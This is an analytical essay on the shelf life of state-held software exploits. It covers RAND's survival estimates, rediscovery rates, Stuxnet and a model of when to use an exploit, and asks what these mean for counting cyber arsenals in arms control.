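# How long cyber exploits last, and what that means for counting cyber arsenals

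## What a cyber arsenal is and why its contents are said to expire

A cyber arsenal is the set of working software exploits that a state holds at a given moment, for espionage or attack. An exploit is a piece of code, or sometimes only a procedure, that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software. States write some exploits themselves, buy others from private firms, and keep them secret. In 2013 a former executive at an American defence contractor told Reuters that his job was to have 25 exploits on a USB stick, "ready to go".

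Most writers on the subject call such holdings perishable. An exploit can stop working without any change to its own code, because the software it targets keeps changing and its maintainers may find and fix the flaw at any time. This matters for states that might one day agree to limit their arsenals, because arms agreements have often relied on counting weapons such as missiles and tanks. A count of exploits could be out of date soon after one side gives it to the other.

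### The terms, in an invented example

Suppose a ministry keeps its documents in a program called Ledgerbox. The program asks every visitor for a password on its front page, but its programmers forgot to repeat the check in a little-used printing feature. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its makers did not allow. A foreign intelligence service notices the omission and writes code, called an exploit, that uses it to read the ministry's files. The service owns the exploit but does not control the vulnerability, which is in every copy of Ledgerbox.

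To control the machine rather than just read its files, the service needs a second exploit, against a flaw in the operating system. It runs the two in sequence, as an exploit chain. Government customers prefer to buy complete chains, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council based on interviews with about thirty people from the trade and from government. Chains make exploits harder to count, because a single repaired flaw can disable a whole chain and one exploit may serve in several chains. Two officials could therefore count the contents of the same USB stick and reach different totals.

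As long as the company behind Ledgerbox doesn't know about the missing check, the vulnerability is a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it. An exploit that relies on it is also called a zero-day. Once the company learns of the problem, it writes a patch, a correction that each customer has to install. The vulnerability is now an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known, usually patched, and still open on every system whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Max Smeets, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, adds a group between these two in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, for vulnerabilities that the maker knows about but hasn't yet patched.

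### From discovery to the last installed patch

An exploit begins when somebody finds a flaw in software, which may have been there for years. Programmers then write code that takes advantage of the flaw and works reliably on real machines. The holder may keep the exploit for a long time before using it. Using it risks detection, which can lead the software's maker to release a patch that users then install, machine by machine.

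Detecting an attack and patching the flaw it used take longer than the phrase "single-use weapon" implies. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the steps. The victim must first realise that it has been attacked. Someone must then analyse the attacking code to find the flaw it used, although the attacker may have designed the code to erase its tracks. The software's maker must write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else and creates no new vulnerability, which can take days or weeks. Only then can users begin to install it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that zero-day attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before discovery.

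Events do not always follow the textbook order, and attackers can start using a flaw after the software's maker has learned of it. Hall and Rowe describe a Microsoft flaw that the researcher Ryan Hanson found in July 2016 and reported to the company that October. Attackers were using it by January 2017, while Microsoft was still working on a fix. The security firm McAfee also found the flaw, told Microsoft on 6 April and published the information a day later. By 9 April an exploit was on sale on the black market. Microsoft released the patch later that month, about nine months after Hanson's discovery.

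A patch can also increase the number of people able to attack, because it draws attention to the flaw. When Microsoft patched another flaw on 11 November 2014, someone published an exploit for it the next day, and attackers were using it by 14 November. A state that had kept such a flaw secret would lose exclusive use of it when the patch came out, and would then compete with other attackers for the machines still unpatched. How long this lasts depends on patch lag, the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system. On some systems, that lag is years long.

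An exploit therefore has no single expiry date. Its shelf life is best defined as the time from when a state first holds it until it stops working against its intended targets. The same exploit may be useless against a well-run ministry within a week but work for years against a neglected water utility. The underlying flaw lasts longer, and its lifespan is also hard to measure. Analysts at RAND, the American research organisation, note that the dates when a flaw entered the software and when patching was complete are typically unknown. They instead measured from the last major update before the flaw's discovery to the release of the patch, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

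### How an exploit loses its value

The best-known way to lose an exploit is to have it detected after use. A holder can also lose one in several ways without doing anything, and in some of these cases gets no sign that anything has changed.

| Event | What happens to the exploit | What the holder is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | A second party finds the same flaw independently and may report it, use it or sell it | Nothing, until a patch or someone else's attack appears |
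| Disclosure | A finder tells the maker or the public, and a patch usually follows | A public advisory, if the maker issues one |
| Leak | An insider or a thief passes the exploit to others | Possibly nothing for a long time |
| Detected use | The target notices the intrusion and analysts trace the flaw | Lost access, then a patch |
| Routine code change | Programmers rewrite the faulty part for unrelated reasons | A failure at the next test or the next attack |
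| New mitigation | The maker adds a general defence that blocks a whole class of exploits | Several exploits failing together |
| Replacement | The target moves to different software or hardware | A failure against that target only |

Holders probably worry most about rediscovery, which specialists also call a collision, because they can do little about it. Two companies found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, within days of each other in 2014. DeSombre Bernsen reports that collisions are increasing and that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone. Buying a capability adds to the doubt, because the buyer often cannot tell whether the seller has also supplied it to someone else.

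A cyber weapon can also expire because of routine changes to its target. According to a reply to Smeets published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the smallest change in a target's configuration can in many circumstances cancel the weapon's effect, and two almost identical targets may need two quite different weapons. A missile does not depend on such small details of its target.

Hall and Rowe use these differences to distinguish two terms that most of the literature treats as the same. A weapon is "single-use" if the first attack leads to a patch that makes it useless, and "perishable" if it loses its effect over time even when nobody uses it. An exploit can be perishable without being single-use. For example, a careful spy may use one fifty times without being noticed, then lose it to an unrelated update. An exploit may also keep working after its flaw is disclosed. Hall and Rowe describe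 a set of Windows flaws known as Hot Potato, some of them reported as early as 2000, which Microsoft said it could not patch without breaking compatibility between versions of Windows.

### Smeets's case that cyber weapons are transitory

Smeets's article *A Matter of Time*, published in the Journal of Strategic Studies in 2018, makes the perishability argument most fully. Smeets uses "transitory" where others say "perishable", meaning that a weapon can cause harm only for a limited period, not that the harm itself is temporary. All weapons age to some extent, but he claims that cyber weapons differ from the rest both in degree and in kind.

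Exploits expire faster than other weapons, which is a difference in degree. Smeets points out that the newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old when he wrote, and that the US Department of Energy runs a large programme to keep the ageing stockpile reliable. No comparable programme could keep an exploit working, and this is a difference in kind. A warhead's owner can inspect it and replace parts, whereas an exploit fails because other people have changed a product that the exploit's owner never possessed. Smeets draws on the strategist Martin Libicki's view that cyberspace is man-made and can therefore be corrected, and adds that the correction may come before an attack as well as after it. Benincasa, also at ETH Zurich, reaches much the same view in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (2026). He writes that updates and independent discovery can make a vulnerability obsolete whatever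 its holder intends, and considers this arguably the most important difference from conventional arms.

Smeets thinks cyber weapons expire at different rates. His six propositions about what makes some last longer concern the type of vulnerability, the attacker's access to it, the payload (the part of the code that does the spying or the damage), and the characteristics of the attacker and defender.

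Smeets gives examples of vulnerabilities in both chips and people. Tests can show whether a chip performs its intended functions, but nobody can test for every unintended one, so a hardware flaw may stay hidden for a long time. Human gullibility lasts even longer, and Smeets quotes a hacker known as the Grugq, who says that giving a man a zero-day gives him access for a day, while teaching him to phish (trick people with deceptive messages) gives him access for life.

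The payload affects how long a weapon lasts because some effects are easier to notice than others. Hall and Rowe relay the argument that a weapon which stops an entire system will draw attention almost at once, whereas one built for espionage may go unnoticed for much longer. Having more targets can shorten a weapon's life, because it is more likely that one of them will raise the alarm, or extend it, because it is more likely that some will be slow to install the patch.

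How long an exploit lasts also depends on the attacker's habits. Smeets cites the Equation Group, which journalists have tied to the US National Security Agency. It stayed hidden for 14 years, using tools that could destroy themselves. By contrast, the Grugq told Forbes that he would not sell to Russian criminals because an exploit in their hands would be "dead in no time". How soon an exploit is detected and the flaw patched also depends on the skill and attention of whoever runs the target.

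In a footnote, Smeets suggests modelling a cyber weapon as an American option, a financial contract that its owner may exercise on any day up to its expiry. In this model, the weapon's value changes at random and sometimes falls sharply because someone else has used the same weapon first. The comparison fits better than one with date-stamped food, because the holder of an exploit cannot know in advance when it will expire.

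Smeets concludes that transience benefits great powers. He also expects it to change states' incentives to cooperate on offensive operations and to require a different pattern of funding from conventional weapons. The need for replacement helps explain the benefit to great powers, because constantly replacing expired stock takes permanent staff and a permanent budget. The Council on Foreign Relations reply supports this with an argument about cost. A tank maker can spread its research spending over many copies, while the maker of a cyber weapon that has to fit a particular target has few copies to spread it over.

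One can also argue the opposite, that if exploits expire, past spending buys no lasting lead and a newcomer does not start decades behind, as it would with nuclear weapons. The answer depends largely on whether a state's strength lies in its stock of exploits or its yearly supply. If it lies in the supply, the largest spender still comes out ahead. Smeets has since told Hear This Idea that exploits are perhaps the least important part of a cyber force, which also needs people, tools, infrastructure and organisation, because most operations, particularly military ones, rely on vulnerabilities that are already known. Similarly, DeSombre Bernsen finds that China prolongs the life of its exploits by continuing to use them as n-days. Expiry may therefore reduce the value of a stock of zero-days much more than it reduces a state's ability to break into systems.

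### Two ways for a count to go stale

The important inference for arms control is that because exploits expire, the inventory keeps changing and any count of it is soon misleading. Benincasa writes that arms control regimes grew up around capabilities that are "observable, attributable and comparatively stable over time", and that cyber capabilities fit this description badly. He goes further and says that they cannot be counted at all, partly because code costs almost nothing to copy. According to the version of the Council on Foreign Relations reply carried by the policy institute CIRSD, military power tracks the number of identical units in the case of tanks. Copying an exploit does not add to an arsenal in the same way, and a single patch can make every copy useless.

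We can set that objection aside for now by assuming that the parties have agreed to count distinct working exploits. The first step of the argument then depends on measurement, and the figures usually come from RAND's study of 200 secret exploits. The last step has a gap, because "a count misleads" can mean that the number is wrong, or that the number is right but the exploits counted have changed.

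An arsenal can stay the same size while its contents change. In an invented example, a state declares 25 exploits on 1 January, and each year it loses a fifth of what it holds and acquires five new ones. Its total therefore stays at 25. After three years the declared number is still correct, but only about 13 of the original exploits still work, and the state has replaced the other 12 or so.

If the same state instead acquires ten exploits a year and still loses the same share of its stock each year, its total rises from 25 to 30, then 34, then about 37. The declared number is now too low because new exploits came in faster than old ones expired. Expiry leads to turnover, the replacement of old exploits by new ones, but turnover makes the declared number wrong only when gains and losses differ.

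A count can go out of date because the total changes or because the exploits behind it change, and which of these does harm depends on what the count is for. A treaty that capped each side at 30 exploits could still work if every exploit were replaced, provided that the total stayed below the cap. A treaty that required a state to destroy particular exploits, or let inspectors return to check items they had recorded earlier, would be in trouble after a year or two even if the total never changed. A government that used the count to judge its own danger would also be in trouble, since 25 exploits against office software and 25 against hospital equipment would appear as the same number in a declaration.

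A state can also declare a wrong number without intending to deceive. An exploit that worked in November may have stopped working after a December update that the state hasn't tested it against. To declare 25 working exploits in good faith, a state would have to test all 25 against current versions of their targets shortly before signing, and retest them regularly for the figure to stay accurate.

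## RAND's study of 200 secret exploits and how long they lasted

How often a state would have to retest its exploits depends on how quickly they fail. Outsiders can hardly measure this, because holders keep their exploits secret and public records cover only flaws that somebody reported or that defenders caught in an attack. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used the private files of a group that writes exploits. They estimated that a flaw stayed out of public knowledge for an average of 6.9 years after the group found it.

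Seven years is a long time for something most writers call perishable, but many exploits in the files didn't last nearly that long. Ablon and Bogart also counted an exploit as dead once its flaw became public, although exploits don't always stop working at that point.

### Where the exploits came from

Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data run from 2002 to 1 March 2016 and cover 207 exploits against products from 64 makers, including 55 against Microsoft products and 39 against Linux. Another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent, were left out because of current operations. These presumably still worked, so leaving them out probably makes lifetimes look slightly shorter than they were.

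Ablon and Bogart consider the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold, but they warn against applying the results to other kinds of collections. They asked several sources for data, and only one provided it.

### How the analysts decided that an exploit was dead

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documents. For each exploit they looked for a birth date (when BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting) and the date of the first reliable version. If an outsider had since made the flaw public, they recorded the date of disclosure as the death date. To find these disclosures, they searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw, looking for function names and other distinctive details. In most cases they didn't have permission to run the exploit against the latest version of its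 target, which would have been the direct test.

The analysts had to use judgement to match private exploits to public reports. One public entry described a flaw as a way to make a system stop responding, while BUSBY had used the same flaw to gain higher privileges. When in doubt, the analysts usually called an exploit dead. They also counted it as dead if anyone had publicly described the flaw, even someone who thought it was an ordinary bug. They could still have missed some dead exploits, because a maker may fix a flaw without announcing it.

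They ended up with seven categories, and used only three of them to estimate lifetimes.

| Status in March 2016 | Exploits | Meaning | Used for the lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | No public trace of the flaw, in a product still under maintenance | Yes |
| Security patch | 69 | An outsider found the flaw, and a patch or advisory followed | Yes |
| Publicly shared | 6 | An outsider described the flaw without recognising it as a security problem | Yes |
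| Code refactor | 21 | Programmers rewrote the code and removed the flaw, apparently without noticing it | No |
| Immortal | 13 | The maker no longer updates the product, so no patch will come | No |
| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself | No |
| Uncertain | 24 | The analysts could not settle the matter | No |

These categories mostly describe how long a flaw stays secret, which is different from an exploit's shelf life. For instance, an exploit in the "code refactor" group fails against the newest version of its target even though nobody has published the flaw it uses.

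### Estimating a lifetime when half the exploits are still alive

The lifetime estimate uses the 127 exploits in those three categories that had a known birth date. By March 2016, 63 of them had died. Averaging their ages at death would underestimate how long exploits last, because it would ignore the 64 still alive. Ablon and Bogart therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

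The method estimates survival step by step as the exploits age. Of the 127, 26 died within a year of discovery, leaving about 79% alive. Five more dropped out of the calculation because the data ended before they were a year old. Of the 96 that the analysts could follow into a second year, 10 died, so about 90% survived it. The estimated share surviving both years is therefore 90% of 79%, or about 71%. Each exploit counts for as long as the analysts could observe it, so they don't have to guess when a living one will die.

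By this method, half of the exploits die within 5.07 years. A quarter die within 1.51 years, and a quarter survive beyond 9.53.

About a fifth of the exploits died in their first year. After that, judging by the study's life table, roughly 11% of the survivors died each year. A plausible reason for the drop is that every batch includes some flaws that other people were about to find anyway, while the rest are harder to find. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* compares this mixture to a supermarket's stock of bread and longer-lasting salted herring.

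The evidence for very long lives is thin because only three exploits were still under observation nine years after discovery. One of them died in the following year, which lowered the estimated share still alive from 33% to 20%, with a margin of error from 4% to 44%. The often-repeated claim that a quarter of exploits last more than nine and a half years therefore depends on when that one exploit died.

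Some exploits were still alive when observation ended, so Ablon and Bogart couldn't calculate the average life directly. They fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that the risk of dying is the same at every age. The death rate is then the number of deaths divided by the total time under observation. The life table implies about 434 years of observation across the 127 exploits, and 63 deaths in 434 years is 0.145 a year. The mean life is one divided by that rate, or 6.9 years.

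The margin of error puts the mean lifespan between 5.39 and 8.84 years. The study's summary wrongly presents this range as the likely lifespan of any given exploit, although a footnote correctly applies it to the average. A single exploit's lifespan is much harder to predict, since a quarter of them die within 18 months.

Smeets expected some types of vulnerability to outlast others. Ablon and Bogart compared exploits by type of flaw, platform, type of attack, and whether the source code was public, and found no statistically significant difference in how long they lasted. With only 63 deaths spread across so many groups, they could easily have missed a real difference. For now, though, a state that declared a list of its exploits could not predict which ones it would soon have to remove.

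Of the nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, seven had died, at an average age of about 17 months, and code changes had removed the flaws behind the other two. The sample is small, but it suggests that a state that buys most of its arsenal may lose it faster than one that writes its own.

### Why the yearly rediscovery figure is lower

The study's other well-known result is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. Ablon explains the calculation in a conference talk, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The analysts divided the 14 years into 365-day periods and added new flaws to the stockpile as BUSBY found them. At the end of each period, they calculated what share of the exploits had died and removed those from the stockpile. The median share was 5.76%. It was 0.87% with 90-day periods and 40% with a single 14-year period, though the 40%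 includes the eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself.

If a stockpile lost 5.76% of its exploits a year, they would last about 17 years on average, not the estimated 6.9. The gap comes mainly from how the analysts counted. Other reasons exploits stop working, such as routine code changes, don't explain it, because both figures leave them out.

The yearly figure is a share of the whole stockpile, including exploits that programmers had unknowingly disabled and exploits whose status was uncertain. Together these made up more than a quarter of the stockpile in a typical year. The lifetime estimate excludes them, so the same number of deaths is a larger share of a smaller group. Timing also matters, because an exploit found a month before the end of a period has had only a month to die.

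Using the median also hides the years with heavy losses. The share of the stockpile that died each year varied so much that its standard deviation, 6.79 percentage points, was larger than the median. Losing a fifth of the stockpile in one year would affect the median no more than losing a tenth.

The lifetime estimate is the better guide for a declared list of working exploits. It implies that about 13% of known, living exploits become public in a year, more than twice the rate in most accounts of the study.

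### The higher rate from public bug reports

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied rediscovery using records of publicly known flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, the encryption software in which Heartbleed appeared. In *Taking Stock*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, they counted how often more than one party had found the same flaw.

Herr and colleagues published the first version of their paper in July 2017. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported that between 15% and 20% of flaws in Android, Chrome and Firefox had a second discoverer within a year, compared with about 6% in the RAND study. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) wrote in *What You See Is What You Get* that two mistakes had been found since publication. In the version revised in October, the overall rediscovery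 rate is 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Herr and colleagues describe this as largely in line with their first results, and it is still above the earlier estimates of 1% to 9%.

An overall rediscovery rate depends heavily on which products are in the sample. Slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues for a panel at the Black Hat security conference cover 2,649 flaws, of which 268, or 10.1%, had a second discoverer. The rate was 21.9% for Android and 2.4% for OpenSSL. Chrome supplied about two-thirds of the sample, and a larger share of Android flaws would have raised the overall rate. Chrome's own rate is 6.2% in the slides but 10.8% in the revised paper.

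The revised 12.7% is close to the 13% that follows from the RAND lifetimes only by coincidence. Herr and colleagues measured the share of publicly reported flaws that someone found twice, whereas the RAND figure is the share of secret exploits that become public in a year. Many people who report flaws to makers use automated testing tools, while some groups like BUSBY take pride in reading code by hand. Ablon and Bogart suggest that different methods may turn up different flaws, which would explain why the public had found so few of BUSBY's.

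The timing of rediscovery is another reason not to apply the Harvard rate to an arsenal. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries took place in the first month after the original flaw's disclosure. Whatever causes this burst, whether publicity, a new testing tool or a new software release, it is little guide to the risk that someone will find a flaw an agency has kept secret for three years. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees said that researchers rush to examine any piece of code where someone has just found a flaw. A secret flaw doesn't attract that attention unless somebody publishes another one nearby. That had happened to 24 of BUSBY's exploits, of which 13 were dead and nine were still alive by 2016.

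In the July abstract, Herr and colleagues nevertheless applied the rate to secret flaws, combining it with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the US National Security Agency was using. They concluded that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. This is possible, but it assumes that criminals and foreign spies find the flaws the agency uses as often as bug reporters find each other's, and no one can test that with the public records.

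The choice of rediscovery rate matters for policy. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was this common, governments should keep fewer flaws for their own use or examine each decision more aggressively. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose any.

### What a rival agency might find

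A government that keeps a flaw secret mainly wants to know whether a rival government has it too. Neither project could measure this. Ablon and Bogart had the files of one private group and could compare them only with public knowledge. They used the overlap between the two as a stand-in for the overlap between rivals, based on an assumption they call weak.

The true overlap could be larger, because rival agencies may search the same products with similar methods. It could also be smaller, because private groups tend to stop looking once they hold a few working exploits for a target. The overlap also depends heavily on how many flaws there are to find. If two agencies each pick three flaws at random from a product that has 100, the chance that they share at least one is about 9%. If the product has only ten, the chance is about 71%. Nobody knows which case is closer for most software.

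Even complete public records would not show whether a rival has found the same flaw, because the rival has every reason to keep quiet. One team told Ablon and Bogart that others found its flaws less than once a year, but a team can count only the cases it learns about. An exploit that two agencies hold in secret still counts as "living" in the RAND data. If the rival then protects its own computers without telling anyone, the exploit no longer works against what may be the most important target, but the public record does not change.

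For arms control, hidden overlap means that two states could declare the same flaw without knowing it. One patch would then shorten both lists.

### How fast a declared list would shrink

Suppose a state declares a list of exploits, and they die at a constant rate λ per year. The share still alive after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. With a mean life of 6.9 years, λ is 1/6.9, or about 0.145. After one year, the share still alive is e^(−0.145), or about 0.87, so about 13% of the list has died. The table compares this curve with the share of BUSBY's exploits that survived to each age, and applies the curve to a list of 25 exploits.

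| Years | Share alive, constant rate | Share of BUSBY's exploits alive at that age | Left of a list of 25, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 22 |
| 2 | 75% | 71% | 19 |
| 3 | 65% | 63% | 16 |
| 5 | 48% | 50% | 12 |
| 10 | 23% | 20% | 6 |

The curve has a quarter of the exploits dead after 2.0 years and three-quarters after 9.6, while the study's own figures are 1.51 and 9.53. The curve overestimates survival in the first year or two and fits reasonably well after that. This error matters less for a declaration than it seems, because a real arsenal contains exploits of many ages, and the older ones have already survived the year when they were most likely to die. A list of only new exploits would lose about a fifth in the first year.

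The total also depends on replacements. If a state acquires r new exploits a year, its stock settles at r/λ, where yearly losses equal yearly gains. At the RAND rate, a state that acquires five exploits a year ends up with about 34, and one that wants to stay at 25 needs between three and four a year. When the intake changes, the stock takes just under five years to move halfway to its new level. If the state with 25 exploits doubled its intake, its stock would eventually approach 50 but would be only about 28 after a year.

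BUSBY's own output allows a rough check, since it found 207 exploits in 14 years, or about 15 a year. If it started with none, the same arithmetic gives about 89 alive at the end. The analysts found that 79 were living or immortal and could not determine the status of another 24, so the estimate is about the right size. The check isn't independent, because part of the same data produced the rate, and BUSBY's output varied a great deal from year to year.

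The number of replacement exploits a state can make depends mostly on staff and money. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit and finished 71% of them within 31 days, although one took 955. The files don't include the time spent finding flaws, but developers put the average search at about a month. At that pace, one full-time developer whose searches always succeeded could produce seven exploits a year, enough to sustain a stock of about 48. Real searches often fail, so the true number is lower. Even so, a state that hired a few more developers could increase its total much faster than expiry would reduce it, so a declared total is more likely to turn out too low than too high.

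The loss rate could be too low because the lifetime estimate leaves out exploits that stop working when programmers change the code. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees said that most of their exploits die this way. BUSBY's files don't support that claim, since they record 21 exploits lost to code changes and 75 to discovery by outsiders. But the analysts could seldom test whether an exploit still worked, so some of the "living" ones may have failed unnoticed. If code changes cause more than half of all losses, the total loss rate is at least twice 0.145. A list would then lose at least a quarter of its exploits in a year and half within about two years and five months.

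Neither rate supports the claim that a count of exploits becomes outdated "quickly", if that means within months. For a state to lose half the exploits on its list in a year, their mean life would have to be about 17 months, roughly a fifth of what Ablon and Bogart estimated. On their figures, most items in a declaration would still be accurate after a year, and about half would be wrong after five, so the declaration's accuracy would depend heavily on how often the parties had to report.

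These figures describe a period that ended in March 2016, and BUSBY found most of the exploits before 2012. AI tools that search code for flaws may have made rediscovery faster since then. The formulas would still apply, with a higher value of λ. At three times the RAND rate, a list would lose about 35% of its exploits in a year, and at five times the rate, it would lose about half.

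## Stuxnet and the choice of when to use an exploit that may expire

A state that expects to lose about an eighth of its exploits each year has a reason to use them soon, but also a reason to wait, because using an exploit may alert the target and the state might need that exploit more next year. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) give a formula for how much should be at stake before an attacker uses an exploit. They applied it first to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

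### What Stuxnet did and how long its exploits lasted

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread in search of the machines that controlled the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. It made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them, and kept the change from showing on the operators' control panel. Axelrod and Iliev, who treat the attack as American and Israeli, report that it disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed Iran's programme by about six months.

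The computers that program such equipment are often cut off from the internet, so Stuxnet spread on USB sticks and over local networks. *Stuxnet dossier*, a technical analysis by the security firm Symantec, lists four flaws in Microsoft software that Stuxnet exploited before any patch existed.

| Flaw in Windows | What it gave Stuxnet | Earlier public trace | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut files | Spread by USB stick | Another worm used it in 2008 | 2 August 2010, completed in March 2015 |
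| Print service | Spread over a local network | A magazine described it in April 2009 | 14 September 2010 |
| Keyboard handling | Higher privileges | None known | October 2010 |
| Task scheduler | Higher privileges | None known | December 2010 |

The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. Microsoft issued the first patch 46 days later and the last after about six months. Asadoorian (2010) noted in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday Roundup* on 15 September that both privilege flaws were still unpatched, although Microsoft had acknowledged them the day before.

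Even people who had the code counted Stuxnet's zero-days differently. eWeek's *Stuxnet Worm* gives three, plus a fourth flaw, evidently the one in the print service, that someone had mentioned publicly in 2009 without Microsoft knowing. Under RAND's rules, the exploit for that flaw would have counted as dead in April 2009, when the magazine *Hakin9* published the details, but it kept working for another 17 months because Microsoft hadn't noticed.

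How long Stuxnet ran undetected depends on the version. Axelrod and Iliev put it at 17 months. The earliest infection Symantec could trace occurred on 23 June 2009, just under a year before VirusBlokAda's report. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe an older version that someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, 31 months before the report. That version closed valves instead of changing centrifuge speeds and used no Microsoft flaws, so its long secrecy doesn't show how well the four zero-days could stay hidden.

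### A formula for when to strike

Axelrod and Iliev describe an exploit by two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it now. Both depend on the target as well as the exploit, since S is higher when the target is careless and P is higher when it is slow to patch.

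The owner knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake in later years, only how often large and small stakes tend to come up. The best policy is therefore a threshold, T, the lowest stake at which the owner will use the exploit. Let p be the chance that a given year's stake reaches T, and G the average stake in the years when it does. A discount factor, w, makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now. The exploit's value to its owner, V, is then

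V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers the years when the owner strikes, collects G and may keep the exploit. The second covers the years when the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − w[pS + (1 − p)P])

where the square bracket is the overall chance that the exploit survives a year under that policy.

Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, and let w be 0.9 and S be 0.2. With P at 0.9 and a threshold of 4, the owner strikes in half of all years and gains 5 on average each time. The bracket is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.9, or 0.55, so V is 2.5 / (1 − 0.495), or about 4.95. The table shows V at every threshold for this exploit and for one that has only an even chance of lasting a year in storage.

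| Use the exploit when the stake is at least | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.68 |

The best threshold falls from 4 to 2 when the exploit becomes more perishable. An owner who still waited for a 4 would see a third of such exploits expire unused. This illustrates the "use it or lose it" argument that a shorter shelf life justifies attacking on less important occasions.

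The same equation gives a quicker rule. Using the exploit now brings the current stake plus wSV, while waiting brings wPV, so the owner should use it whenever the stake exceeds w(P − S)V, the value of the future opportunities lost by using it. This threshold is about 3.1 in the first example and 1.2 in the second.

RAND's exploit lifetimes imply a P of about 0.87. With that P and the other numbers unchanged, thresholds of 3 and 4 have almost exactly the same value, so the owner of a typical secret exploit would do better to wait than to use it on smaller occasions.

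The best time to use an exploit also depends on how much the stakes vary. If every year is worth the same, waiting gains nothing and the owner should use the exploit at once. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who steal credit card details. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The owner should then wait for a roll of at least 5 instead of 4 in the example with P at 0.9, and at least 3 instead of 2 with P at 0.5. Rare, very large stakes therefore offset some of the pressure to use an exploit early before it expires.

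Anything that shortens an exploit's shelf life should add to the pressure to use it early. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the trade in exploits does this, because when more people are paid to look for flaws, someone else is more likely to find any given exploit, so its owner should use it sooner. An arms agreement could have the same effect. If a state expected to lose an exploit by showing it to inspectors next month, P would be close to zero, and the formula would favour using it before the inspection, however little was at stake, unless the attack itself carried a penalty.

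### How well the model fits Stuxnet and the other cases

Axelrod and Iliev judge that Stuxnet probably had fairly good stealth and, because it relied on four zero-days, low persistence. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's programme was worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than after. All three factors favoured using the worm as soon as possible, and they conclude that the attackers apparently did.

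If each of four exploits has an 87% chance of surviving a year, independently of the others, the chance that all four survive is about 57%. That makes the claim about persistence plausible on paper, but Stuxnet didn't need all four. It could also spread through shared folders, infected project files for the Siemens control software, and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in October 2008. Its makers could also replace parts. The June 2009 version used a different privilege-escalation exploit, for a flaw that Microsoft patched that year, and the 2010 versions carried two new ones.

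The shortcut exploit also lasted longer in use than the argument assumes. *A Fanny Equation*, by the antivirus company Kaspersky, traces it to an earlier worm, Fanny, which the Equation Group apparently wrote in July 2008. Kaspersky had a copy of Fanny by that December, but its software labelled the worm as a variant of ordinary criminal malware and nobody looked closely. The exploit therefore survived at least 20 months of use before Microsoft patched the flaw. Stuxnet began to use it only in March 2010. Kaspersky's researchers believe the Equation Group had the exploit years before Stuxnet's makers did, so the delay may show only that the makers received it late.

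The second case is an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which spread to 30,000 workstations. The attack had little stealth, since the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggested that it was written in haste. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the timing to high stakes, assuming that Iran's leaders felt they had to respond to Stuxnet quickly.

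Chinese espionage is harder to explain, because it went on for years when nothing exceptional was at stake. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its exploits to expire soon, or may have expected many victims to miss the spying, since some took years to notice it.

Only Axelrod and Iliev's last case goes against their model, and it involves no computers. In September 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days. But China controlled 97% of the world's exports, and the cutoff prompted Japan, the United States and others to invest in supplies elsewhere. China could have kept this means of pressure for years if it hadn't used it, but one use largely spoiled it, so they conclude that China should have saved it for a bigger crisis.

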